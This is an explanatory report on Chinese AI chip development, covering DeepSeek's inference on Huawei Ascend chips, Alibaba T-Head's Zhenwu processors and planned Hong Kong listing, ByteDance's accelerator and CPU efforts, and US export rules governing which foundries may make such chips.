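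The wait was short in large part because DeepSeek had already processed 97.2 percent of the incoming tokens in earlier requests and could take the results from its cache. The chips had to compute only about 2,800 new tokens for an average prompt. DeepSeek therefore lists two prompt-processing speeds for each chip, 929,600 tokens per second with the cache and 26,030 without it, and the lower one is the better measure of the chip's performance.

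*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a digest of brokers' notes on the Chinese finance site 中财网, compares the 950DT with an unnamed rival chip. With few users, the 950DT produced a single answer at 94 percent of the rival's speed. At full load, it managed 33 percent of the rival's throughput for prompts and 42 percent for answers. This evidence is weak because the digest is second-hand and the rival can't be identified, but the pattern is plausible. A company serving millions of users would need two to three times as many chips to match the rival, though one user would hardly notice the difference.

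Shan and Patel nevertheless consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to run mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. That will depend largely on how many chips Huawei can deliver.

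## Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and its Zhenwu processors

T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, works mainly for Alibaba Cloud, the group's data-centre business, whereas Huawei sells its Ascend chips to companies that run their own data centres. Alibaba Cloud uses some of T-Head's Zhenwu AI processors for the group's Qwen models and rents out computing time on the others. In September 2026 T-Head applied to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so outside investors may soon own part of it.

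### From processor cores to AI chips

Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging C-Sky Microsystems, a chip design company it bought that year, with the chip unit of DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). T-Head's first products included the Xuantie processor cores, which other companies can build into their own chips. The cores use RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands) that anyone may use without paying a fee.

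In 2019 T-Head introduced the Hanguang 800, an AI chip for inference only, and in 2021 the Yitian 710, an Arm-based general-purpose server processor. Work on the PPU, a chip for both training and inference, began around 2020, according to a timeline that Caixin Global labels as AI-generated in *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026). The same timeline puts the RISC-V team's move to DAMO Academy after March 2023, though *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (杨, 2026) still lists Xuantie among T-Head's products.

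T-Head also designs storage controllers, network chips and radio tags for tracking goods. gmt8press puts shipments of the tags in the hundreds of millions. The tags have little to do with AI, but an AI data centre needs the other chips. Server processors prepare the data, storage controllers fetch them and network chips carry them between machines.

Alibaba said little about the PPU while T-Head was developing it. The chip came to public attention in September 2025, when the state broadcaster CCTV showed it in a report on a China Unicom computing centre, as Wallstreetcn's *Another giant after Baidu! Alibaba is reportedly planning to spin off T-head* (2026) recounts. According to Caixin Global, CCTV reported that the chip matched Nvidia's H20 overall and exceeded Huawei's Ascend 910B in memory and bandwidth. The comparison appears to rest on specifications, which don't show how fast one runs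 a real model.

T-Head's owners raised its registered capital from 10 million yuan to 300 million in early 2023 and to 1 billion ($148 million) in June 2026. These figures come from *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. A single advanced chip can cost more than 1 billion yuan to develop, so Alibaba must have funded most of T-Head's chip development in other ways.

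### Three generations of Zhenwu

T-Head launched the PPU commercially in January 2026 as the Zhenwu 810E, with 96 gigabytes of memory and links of 700 gigabytes per second to other chips. Its successor, the M890, followed on 20 May. According to Alibaba's announcement (2026), the M890 has 144 gigabytes of memory, links of 800 gigabytes per second and three times the performance of the 810E. It handles number formats from 32-bit (FP32) down to 4-bit (FP4).

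Computing speed tripled, while memory capacity grew by half and link speed by a seventh. Prompt processing should therefore speed up more than answer generation, which depends on memory bandwidth. Alibaba did not disclose the chip's memory bandwidth. The M890 has as much memory as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but the Ascend's links are rated two and a half times as fast.

"Three times the performance" is also hard to interpret because the announcement includes no figure for operations per second. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can by itself quadruple a chip's peak speed, so the shorter numbers could account for the whole gain if Alibaba compared the M890 in FP4 with the 810E in a longer format. A threefold gain in the same format would mean that T-Head had greatly improved the hardware.

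Alibaba has not disclosed who manufactures the Zhenwu chips or on what process node. In 2021 it did disclose that the Yitian 710 used a 5 nm process, but US restrictions have since made a Chinese designer's choice of foundry a sensitive subject. Without knowing the foundry and process node, outsiders can't properly estimate the chips' yield, their cost or how many T-Head could obtain.

T-Head designed a switch chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, to go with the M890. It carries 25.6 terabits, or 3.2 terabytes, per second, which equals the full traffic of four M890s. Alibaba says the switch can connect 64 M890s at full speed, but that would take 16 switch chips, assuming Alibaba counts bandwidth the same way for both products. Alibaba's Panjiu AL128 supernode holds 128 accelerators in one rack. Alibaba describes the rack's bandwidth as on the scale of petabytes per second, but the links of 128 chips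 add up to only about 102 terabytes, or a tenth of a petabyte, per second. Either Alibaba's figure includes something else, such as memory bandwidth, or it is very imprecise.

T-Head unveiled its next chip, the V900, in September 2026 and said it had three times the computing performance of the M890, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). In May, T-Head had planned the chip for the third quarter of 2027, as TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* noted. By November, mass production was scheduled for the first quarter of 2027. 中财网's transcript of Alibaba's November earnings call (2026) adds that large clusters of V900s should enter commercial use in the second quarter and that another chip, the J900, will follow in 2028. Like Huawei, Alibaba has moved its next chip forward without saying how many it can get.

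### How a cloud company uses its own chip

Alibaba Cloud sells T-Head's computing power in two main ways. Customers can rent machines with Zhenwu chips and run their own software on them. They can also send requests to a model that Alibaba operates on its Model Studio platform and pay by the token. In the second case, the customer sees the model's answers and the price, and Alibaba chooses the chip.

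Alibaba can therefore design the model, chip and data centre to suit one another. Its Qwen3.8-Max model, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). At eight bits each, the parameters take up 2,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of almost 17 M890s. At four bits, they need 1,200 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1,152 gigabytes in a server with eight M890s. Alibaba could make the model fit by shrinking it slightly, putting more memory on each chip or linking more than eight chips.

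Alibaba links 128 chips in a rack with about 18,400 gigabytes of memory, which leaves plenty of room for the key-value caches of many users. AIX财经's *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* (2026), an analysis of T-Head's planned listing, reports that Alibaba Cloud uses M890 supernodes to serve Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A cloud company can also make good use of an imperfect chip. Alibaba Cloud runs different makes of chip and has software that assigns work among them. If a Zhenwu chip runs ten popular models well and others badly, Alibaba can run those ten on it and the rest on Nvidia hardware. A company that bought the same chip for its own data centre would have to accept poor performance on the other models.

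Another reason to design chips in-house is that Alibaba avoids paying an outside designer's profit margin. Chief executive Eddie Wu told analysts on 19 November that profit margins in cloud and AI would probably improve significantly by 2028 as domestic supply grows, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of the group's new AI chips after 2027. Alibaba will also buy more chips for inference from other companies, including Chinese ones.

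Wu also said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. This is a change, because Chinese developers have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference, as 凤凰网's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) points out. But training a large model includes many smaller runs and later refinements, and Wu did not say which of these the chips were doing. He expected them to fully support training at the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027, which suggests that they did not yet do so.

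A shortage of chips is limiting Alibaba's growth, and T-Head's designs can ease it only as fast as manufacturers can produce them. On the same call, Wu lowered the forecast for cloud revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 50 percent to between 30 and 45 percent, 凤凰网 reports.

### Moving a model from Nvidia's software

SAIL is T-Head's counterpart to CUDA and Huawei's CANN. T-Head introduced it in May 2026 and opened its source code in July, according to *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026). Outside programmers can now inspect the code, correct errors and add routines.

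The work of moving a model from Nvidia's chips to T-Head's depends mainly on how the developers wrote the model. If they used only standard PyTorch operations, SAIL can in principle replace Nvidia's routines with its own, and little of the model's code has to change. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) says that T-Head's chips are compatible with the mainstream AI frameworks.

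Many large models also contain routines that engineers wrote directly for Nvidia chips to speed up attention or other steps. Engineers have to translate these for the new chip and then adjust them. An attention routine's block size, for example, may waste space or fail on a chip with a different amount of local memory. A model that runs on many chips at once also needs new communication routines. Engineers may also have to divide the model differently, because a division that suits servers with eight chips rarely suits a rack with 128.

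They then have to check that the results still agree. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the sum. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. A chip that adds the two ones first gets 2,050. Such differences seldom matter in a single answer, but they can build up over the many thousands of steps in training. Engineers therefore train the model on both kinds of chip for a while and compare how quickly its errors fall. It makes sense to look for slow steps only after this check.

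A developer told AIX财经 that companies choosing a new chip consider the price, the staff time needed to switch, the risk to their business and who will help when something breaks. Nvidia and Huawei have had much longer to build that support. A customer that pays Alibaba by the token avoids these problems because Alibaba's engineers have already moved the model to the new chip.

### Deliveries, revenue and customers

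Alibaba has released figures for T-Head's business on three occasions in 2026.

| Announced | Chips delivered in total | Outside customers | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 470,000 by February | more than 400 | annualised revenue above 10 billion yuan |
| 20 May | 560,000 by April | more than 400 | 20 industries |
| 20 August | no new total | more than 650 | more than 20 industries |

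These are all the company's own claims, but the research firm IDC ranks T-Head third in China's data-centre market by shipments, behind Nvidia and Huawei, which supports the claim that it delivers in volume. The totals include every chip since deliveries began, and those up to April predate the launch of the M890. If all 560,000 were 810Es, they would have the computing power of about 187,000 M890s.

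Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so T-Head may not have earned 10 billion yuan in any actual year. According to 杨, Wu used a phrase that gives little more than the order of magnitude.

T-Head delivered about 90,000 chips between February and April, or 540,000 a year at that rate. The rough revenue figure of 10 billion yuan would then come to about 18,500 yuan ($2,700) per chip, roughly a tenth of the price of an Nvidia H200. The real price may be considerably higher, because 10 billion was a minimum and deliveries may have been slower when Wu spoke. Still, the estimate raises the possibility that T-Head supplies its parent at a low internal price.

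Alibaba's accounts don't show how much revenue T-Head earns. Chip sales to Alibaba Cloud count as revenue for T-Head but are excluded from the group's consolidated revenue, which includes only sales to outside customers. Since the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba has also reported T-Head and the cloud business as one segment, without a separate figure for T-Head. The segment's revenue that quarter was 48.4 billion yuan.

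On Alibaba's earnings call in March, Wu said that more than 60 percent of the T-Head chips deployed through Alibaba Cloud served external customers. He didn't say how many of the 470,000 chips were deployed that way, so the percentage can't be applied to the total. An Alibaba news article from August attributes all 650 customers to the M890 alone, while the results announcement attributes them to the Zhenwu chips in general. The announcement is more plausible, since T-Head already had over 400 customers before the M890 came out.

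AIX财经 lists the power company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the carmaker Xpeng and the social network Weibo among the customers that Alibaba named in January. Their use of the chips shows that the processors can handle varied commercial work, but gives little indication of whether T-Head could sell chips on its own.

A company that rents computing time may choose Alibaba Cloud because of the price or the Qwen models, or because its data are already there. It can stop after a month. Alibaba pays for the chips, writes the software, replaces faulty parts and bears the loss if demand falls. A company that buys chips takes on all of these risks for several years, and has to trust that T-Head will support the product for that long. The number of customers also doesn't show how much each one uses, since a short trial and a contract for thousands of chips each count as one customer.

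Sales of hardware to companies that run their own data centres would be better evidence. The China Unicom project may be such a sale, and Alibaba sells some equipment. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that the cloud segment's revenue from outside customers grew by 64 percent in that quarter, and by 67 percent excluding "compute equipment solutions". Equipment sales therefore grew more slowly than the rest, and Alibaba has not said how much of the equipment contained T-Head chips.

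### The Hong Kong listing

T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September 2026, and Alibaba disclosed the filing on 10 November. The exchange has cleared Alibaba to spin off T-Head but has not yet approved the listing, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). Alibaba owns all of T-Head and expects to keep control after the spin-off. It had not settled the size of the offering. T-Head plans to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027, according to a Reuters report that 杨 cites.

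Alibaba gave several reasons for listing T-Head, according to Yicai Global. Investors could value T-Head separately, and those who want to own only a chip company could buy its shares. T-Head could raise money and borrow in its own name, leaving Alibaba more money for other uses. Alibaba also expects a listing to raise T-Head's profile with customers, suppliers and possible partners.

The reported offering would cover between a fifth and a third of Alibaba's capital expenditure in the June quarter, which was 67.7 billion yuan, or about $10 billion. The money would matter much more to T-Head, whose main costs are designing chips and paying for their manufacture. T-Head could also use listed shares to attract and keep engineers. Wallstreetcn reported in January that Alibaba planned to give employees part of T-Head before any listing.

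The main difficulty is that T-Head would have to serve both Alibaba and its competitors. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all buy AI chips in large numbers and compete with Alibaba in AI or cloud computing. A rival that bought from T-Head would depend on Alibaba for chips and would have to reveal something about its plans when it ordered. AIX财经 expects some rivals to prefer independent Chinese suppliers such as Cambricon and Hygon.

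Nine days after Alibaba disclosed the filing, Wu said that T-Head's flagship chips would go first to Alibaba's own model development and its close partners, according to Yicai Global. That makes sense for Alibaba while chips are scarce, but rivals will have to wait longest for the best chips. T-Head could also end up turning away customers who would pay more, which would hurt its future shareholders.

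The price Alibaba pays for T-Head's chips is a second source of conflict. Suppose T-Head sold its parent 300,000 chips a year. Raising the price of each by 10,000 yuan would move 3 billion yuan of profit from Alibaba Cloud to T-Head and leave the group's total unchanged. At present Alibaba has no reason to care about the price, because it owns both. After the listing it would own only part of T-Head, so it would gain from a low price at the expense of the other shareholders. To prevent this, Hong Kong's rules require fair terms for transactions between a listed company and its controlling shareholder and, for large deals, a vote by independent shareholders. But fair terms are hard to establish for a chip with hardly any other buyers.

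A prospectus would answer much of this. It should show how much of T-Head's revenue comes from Alibaba, how the two companies set prices, whether T-Head makes a profit, and how much it depends on its largest customers and suppliers. Because T-Head filed confidentially, the prospectus would normally become public only after the exchange has held its listing hearing, and none had appeared by early December 2026. Even once published, it may not name the manufacturer of the Zhenwu chips, since Hong Kong prospectuses often identify major suppliers only by a letter.

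## ByteDance's attempt to design its own accelerator and server processor

ByteDance started a chip team in 2019, a year after Alibaba founded T-Head, but it has not yet launched an AI chip. It would use one mainly for its own services, such as the chatbot Doubao, and for its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The company has never publicly disclosed its progress in chip design, according to the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). Almost everything known about the effort therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, sometimes about different chips.

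### The accelerator project

The Chinese business outlet LatePost dates the start of ByteDance's chip effort to 2019, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). Reuters dates it to 2022, when ByteDance began hiring chip staff in earnest. Both dates can be right if a small team worked for several years before the company expanded it. LatePost reports that the team modelled its accelerator on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), hoping to run ByteDance's own AI models faster and with less power.

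In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on a 5 nm AI chip. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance and Broadcom partner to develop AI chips*, TSMC was to manufacture the chip, which was meant to comply with US export rules. Production was due to begin in 2025. Fast Company Middle East reported that the design was well under way but had not reached tape-out. Fortune's *TikTok owner ByteDance talks with US tech firm Broadcom* (2024) treated the deal as a possibility and noted that Broadcom had until then sold ByteDance mostly server and networking equipment. In September 2024, Ma and Liu's *ByteDance Steps Up AI Chip Efforts* reported that ByteDance wanted to mass-produce two chips it had designed by 2026, also made by TSMC.

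Reuters published the next detailed report, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026), on 11 February 2026. According to the report, ByteDance was developing an inference chip codenamed SeedChip. (Seed is its AI research team.) The company expected samples by the end of March and planned to make at least 100,000 units in 2026. One source said it might gradually raise production to 350,000. ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung, which could both manufacture the chip and supply scarce memory for it.

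A ByteDance spokesperson told Reuters that the information about the project was inaccurate but did not say whether this meant the manufacturer, the quantities, the schedule or the whole report. Samsung declined to comment. LatePost's later account makes it likely that some project existed.

It is also unclear whether SeedChip was developed from the Broadcom design. If it was, ByteDance would have had to redo the physical layout to move from TSMC to Samsung. US rules limit what either foundry may make for Chinese customers, so the move alone would not have solved ByteDance's manufacturing problem.

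### How a TPU-style chip differs from a graphics processor

A graphics processor (GPU), such as Nvidia's, has thousands of small arithmetic units that programmers can use for almost any calculation. In a traditional GPU, each step involves fetching an instruction, reading numbers from a nearby store, calculating, and writing the result back. Google designed the TPU to skip most of this for matrix multiplication. Jouppi and colleagues at Google described the first version in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). At its centre is a fixed grid of multipliers with 256 rows and 256 columns, which works as follows:

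1. The chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per multiplier, and leaves them there.
2. It feeds input numbers in from the left. At each tick of the clock, every number moves one multiplier to the right.
3. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its own parameter, adds the product to a running total from the multiplier above, and passes the new total down.
4. The finished totals come out at the bottom.

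The chip reads each input once, uses it 256 times, and writes the running totals to memory only when they are complete. This saves a lot of energy because moving a number can take more energy than multiplying it. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that, on a 45 nm chip, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one byte from a small on-chip memory takes about 1.25 picojoules. Reading a new byte for every multiplication would therefore use about six times as much energy as the multiplication itself. Using the same byte for 256 multiplications adds only about 0.005 picojoules to each.

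The first TPU ran at 700 million cycles per second, so its 65,536 multipliers could perform about 92 trillion operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Jouppi and colleagues reported 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the GPUs and general-purpose processors of the time. The gap is much smaller now because Nvidia has added matrix units to its own chips.

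The fixed grid is less flexible. A 300-by-300 matrix does not fit into one 256-by-256 block, so the chip has to use four, and the parameters fill only 34 percent of the places. Like other AI chips, a TPU needs large batches, because loading a block takes 256 ticks while feeding in one token's data takes one. Doubao usually has enough users to fill these batches.

A multiplier grid is less helpful for choosing which videos to show on TikTok, because recommendation systems look up entries scattered across very large tables. Google added separate units for these lookups to later TPUs. ByteDance has not published the size of its chip's grid or said whether the chip has similar units.

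### Tape-out and a disappointing result

LatePost reported in November that the accelerator had reached tape-out in 2026 but performed below expectations, and that the team was developing a successor. The chip is probably SeedChip, although the dates barely match. Manufacturing takes about three months, so ByteDance would have had to submit the design around New Year to receive samples by the end of March. If it submitted the design later, it was already behind the schedule that Reuters reported.

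ByteDance has not explained what went wrong. The chip may run at a lower clock speed than the simulations predicted, its memory may be too slow, or the software may leave much of the grid idle. The company could improve the software on chips it already has, but a hardware fault would usually require another tape-out. Chip companies normally start on the next design before they have finished with the last, so the existence of a successor doesn't reveal the cause.

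There is no public evidence that ByteDance has received the 100,000 units it reportedly planned for 2026. If the company started the successor this year, the chip would reach data centres in 2028 or 2029, assuming the usual two to three years of development. The team could shorten that by reusing much of the first design.

Shi Yunfeng, who joined ByteDance in 2018 and ran its AI chip team, has submitted his resignation and is handing over his duties, TechNode reports. He also led work on data processing units, which take over networking and storage tasks from a server's main processor. His reasons are not public, so it is unclear whether the chip's poor performance contributed to his departure.

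ByteDance may also be trying a different kind of accelerator. Liu and Osawa's *China's ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq* (May 2026) describes an inference chip structured like the language processing units of the American company Groq. Groq's original chips keep the model's parameters in memory on the processor itself, so they can generate answers very quickly without high-bandwidth memory. But each chip holds only a tiny part of a large model, so an operator may need hundreds of them to run one. ByteDance is working on its version with InnoStar, a Chinese memory start-up in which it has invested. This chip could be the successor that LatePost mentioned or a separate project.

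### The server processor and the work with Qualcomm

ByteDance is also designing a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a server's operating system and assigns work to the accelerators. AI agents have increased the demand for CPUs. An agent may search the web, run a program and query a database before it answers, and much of that work runs on a CPU while the accelerator is idle or processes other requests.

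Mo and Potkin of Reuters reported on the project in May 2026. ByteDance buys its CPUs from Intel and AMD, which had raised prices by 10 to 35 percent from one quarter to the next. Intel had also warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months. ByteDance was therefore pursuing two designs for its own data centres, one based on Arm and one on RISC-V. A large amount of server software runs on Arm, while RISC-V is free to use. By working on both, ByteDance could put off the choice until it had to pay for large-scale manufacture.

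Reuters' sources said the project was at an early stage, but a month later one of Chen's sources said ByteDance had been using an early version of its CPU since late 2025. The two accounts are compatible if Reuters' sources meant the next generation. Chen reports that ByteDance aims to finish the next-generation design by early 2027 and begin mass production in the second half of that year. It might bring the tape-out forward because demand is urgent.

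The CPU therefore seems to be further along than the accelerator. It is also easier to deploy, since ByteDance can license Arm's cores and run existing software on them, whereas a new accelerator needs its own compiler and libraries.

Chen names Qualcomm, the American company best known for smartphone chips, as ByteDance's partner on the CPU. Qualcomm is supposed to speed up development and help secure manufacturing capacity. Other reports from the same weeks connect Qualcomm with different chips:

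- On 26 May Bloomberg reported a deal for millions of application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips built for one kind of task, to run ByteDance's AI agents. Reuters could not verify this, according to Singh (2026), in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*. Another Bloomberg source said that Qualcomm would also take a design ByteDance had already finished through production, as Quartz (2026) recounts.
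- On 24 June Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance* described negotiations whose outcome was still uncertain. One source said they concerned video processing units, with mass production to start by the end of the year. Such chips compress and convert video, of which TikTok has an enormous amount.

Qualcomm may be working on more than one of these chips, but some of the coverage has treated them as one. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the Qualcomm-backed chip as an AI accelerator, a week after Chen's sources had called it a CPU. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* attributed the Groq-like structure to the CPU in Reuters' report. It also suggested that ByteDance had no chip design teams of its own, which is hard to reconcile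 with DIGITIMES' figure of more than 1,000 employees.

AI accelerators and server CPUs can't replace each other. A CPU has far fewer multiplying units, so even a very good one would hardly reduce ByteDance's need for accelerators.

### When an in-house chip pays for itself

The cost of designing a chip is much the same whether the company then makes a thousand or a million, so an in-house design pays only above a certain volume. Let *F* be the fixed cost of the design, *P* the price of a bought chip, *c* the cost of making an in-house chip, and *k* the number of in-house chips needed to do the work of one bought chip. The break-even volume is then:

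*N* = *F* / (*P*/*k* − *c*)

The table uses illustrative figures: a fixed cost of $500 million, $15,000 for a bought chip and $5,000 for an in-house one.

| In-house chips needed to replace one bought chip | Saving per in-house chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.5 | $5,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | $2,500 | 200,000 |
| 2.5 | $1,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | none | never |

A chip that falls well short of its target speed can turn a sensible project into a loss. With these costs, the 100,000 units that ByteDance reportedly planned for 2026 would recover the design cost only if three of its chips could replace two bought ones. At 350,000 units, it could use about 2.3 of its own chips for each bought one and still recover the design cost.

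ByteDance has not published its design costs or the cost of each chip, but $500 million is a plausible figure for design. A team of 1,000, at an assumed $150,000 per person per year, would cost $450 million over three years, before photomasks, software licences and fees to a partner such as Broadcom. Part of that $450 million would be spent on the CPU and the other chips the team designs.

The price of a bought chip depends on which chip ByteDance would otherwise buy. At an assumed $25,000, an Nvidia H200 costs more than the chip in the table, but it is faster. If ByteDance needed four of its own chips to replace each H200, the break-even volume would be 400,000. The extra chips would also need more servers, network links and electricity, which the formula leaves out.

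The formula also assumes that ByteDance can buy as many chips as it wants. When it can't get Nvidia's chips at any price, the alternative to its own design is a slower Chinese chip or no chip, so an in-house chip can be worthwhile even if it costs more per unit of work. A credible in-house design might also help ByteDance negotiate lower prices from its suppliers.

ByteDance can afford the attempt. Mo and colleagues reported that it planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI procurement in 2026, and $500 million is about 2 percent of that. ByteDance cannot recover what it spent on the first accelerator, so the successor has to earn back only its own cost.

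### What ByteDance buys in the meantime

One of Reuters' sources said more than half of the 160 billion yuan was to go to Nvidia chips and the in-house chip. By May the budget for AI infrastructure had grown by a quarter to about 200 billion yuan, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is building its own CPUs on Arm and RISC-V*. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the roughly 10,000 H200s that had reached ByteDance by August cost $250 million to $300 million, less than 3 percent of the $11 billion or more set aside in February for Nvidia chips and the in-house chip. ByteDance may have spent much of the rest on Nvidia chips for data centres abroad or moved it to Chinese suppliers.

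Huawei has been one of those suppliers since at least 2024. Reuters reported in September 2024 that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July.

ByteDance has since turned to smaller companies. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 18 June that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chip designer, at a favourable price. On the same day, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips* described a purchase of 50,000 as still under negotiation. The deal would cover Iluvatar's Zhikai chips for inference and its Tiangai chips for training, and would make Iluvatar ByteDance's third Chinese supplier of AI chips. The first two are probably Huawei and Cambricon, the largest independent Chinese suppliers. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that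 Iluvatar was expected to deliver 50,000 or more chips in 2026 and that ByteDance was considering a similar arrangement with Baidu.

The order of 50,000 chips is half the number of SeedChips that ByteDance reportedly planned to make in the same year. Buying chips saves ByteDance the cost and delay of designing them, but its engineers have to adapt their software to each new make of chip. That work is worthwhile for an order of this size, but much less so for a few hundred chips.

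### Training Seed-OSS on Chinese chips

In early December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive in ByteDance's Seed team, said at the company's scholarship awards that it had also used Chinese chips to pre-train its Seed-OSS models, according to Eastmoney's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. ByteDance had released Seed-OSS in 2025 for anyone to download. Zhu said the experience would help the team train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips.

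Zhu did not name the chips' manufacturer. The chips can't have been SeedChips if SeedChip reached tape-out only in 2026. Huawei is a likely candidate, since Reuters reported in September 2024 that ByteDance planned to train a model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 910B, though ByteDance denied the report at the time.

Seed-OSS is small by current standards. According to ByteDance's release notes, the main version has 36 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ in total. If ByteDance used the best version of the 910B and ran it at 40 percent of peak speed, 2,000 chips could have trained the model in about 100 days.

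Seed estimates that the leading foreign laboratories train their models on nearly 200 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). Training a model on that much text, with ten times as many active parameters as Seed-OSS, would require about 170 times as much computing. At the same speed, that would occupy more than 330,000 of the older Huawei chips for 100 days, over ten times as many as Huawei had reportedly delivered to ByteDance by July 2024. Zhu said only that domestic chips "may" provide key support for large-scale training in future, whereas Alibaba's Eddie Wu had already said that T-Head chips were training the next Qwen model.

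## Who can manufacture the designs

A Chinese company with a finished design for an advanced chip can send it to a foreign foundry, usually TSMC or Samsung, or to SMIC at home. The foreign foundries have better machines, but US rules limit what they may make for Chinese customers and bar them from working for Huawei without a licence. SMIC takes orders from all of these customers but has to work without EUV lithography.

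### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, yet many of the Ascend chips it sold in 2024 and 2025 contained TSMC dies. The dies came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way in 2024. That October, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

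CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* puts the number of dies at two million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, whom Reuters quoted in April 2025, puts it at almost three million. Epoch AI's figure of $500 million is consistent with both estimates. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that buys 50,000 wafers, each with room for about 80 dies of the size Huawei used. If 63 percent of the dies worked, which is plausible for TSMC, Huawei would have received about 2.5 million good ones.

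The Ascend 910C needs two dies, and some packages fail during assembly. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS expected about 750,000 finished chips from the stock of dies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stock in 2026. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the affair.

### What foreign foundries may make

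In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or finer to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. The order applied only to TSMC. In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and added 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to its restricted list.

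Under the January rule, BIS presumes that any logic die made on a 16/14 nm or finer process is an AI chip for data centres. A foundry or packaging company then needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

1. **The designer vouches for the chip.** A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can state that the chip's performance is below the limits. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China are not eligible.
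2. **The foundry packages the chip.** It must do so outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **An approved packaging company does the work** and confirms the same count. The first list had 24 companies, among them TSMC and Samsung but no Chinese ones.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS counts all the advanced dies in a package together, because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and have another company combine them. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but some chips with fewer transistors turned out to exceed the performance limits.

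A Chinese designer that wants to use a foreign foundry therefore has to accept a smaller, slower chip and give up Chinese packaging. The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the density of its process. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm process, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors fit on 134 square millimetres, a fifth of the area of one computing die in a 910C.

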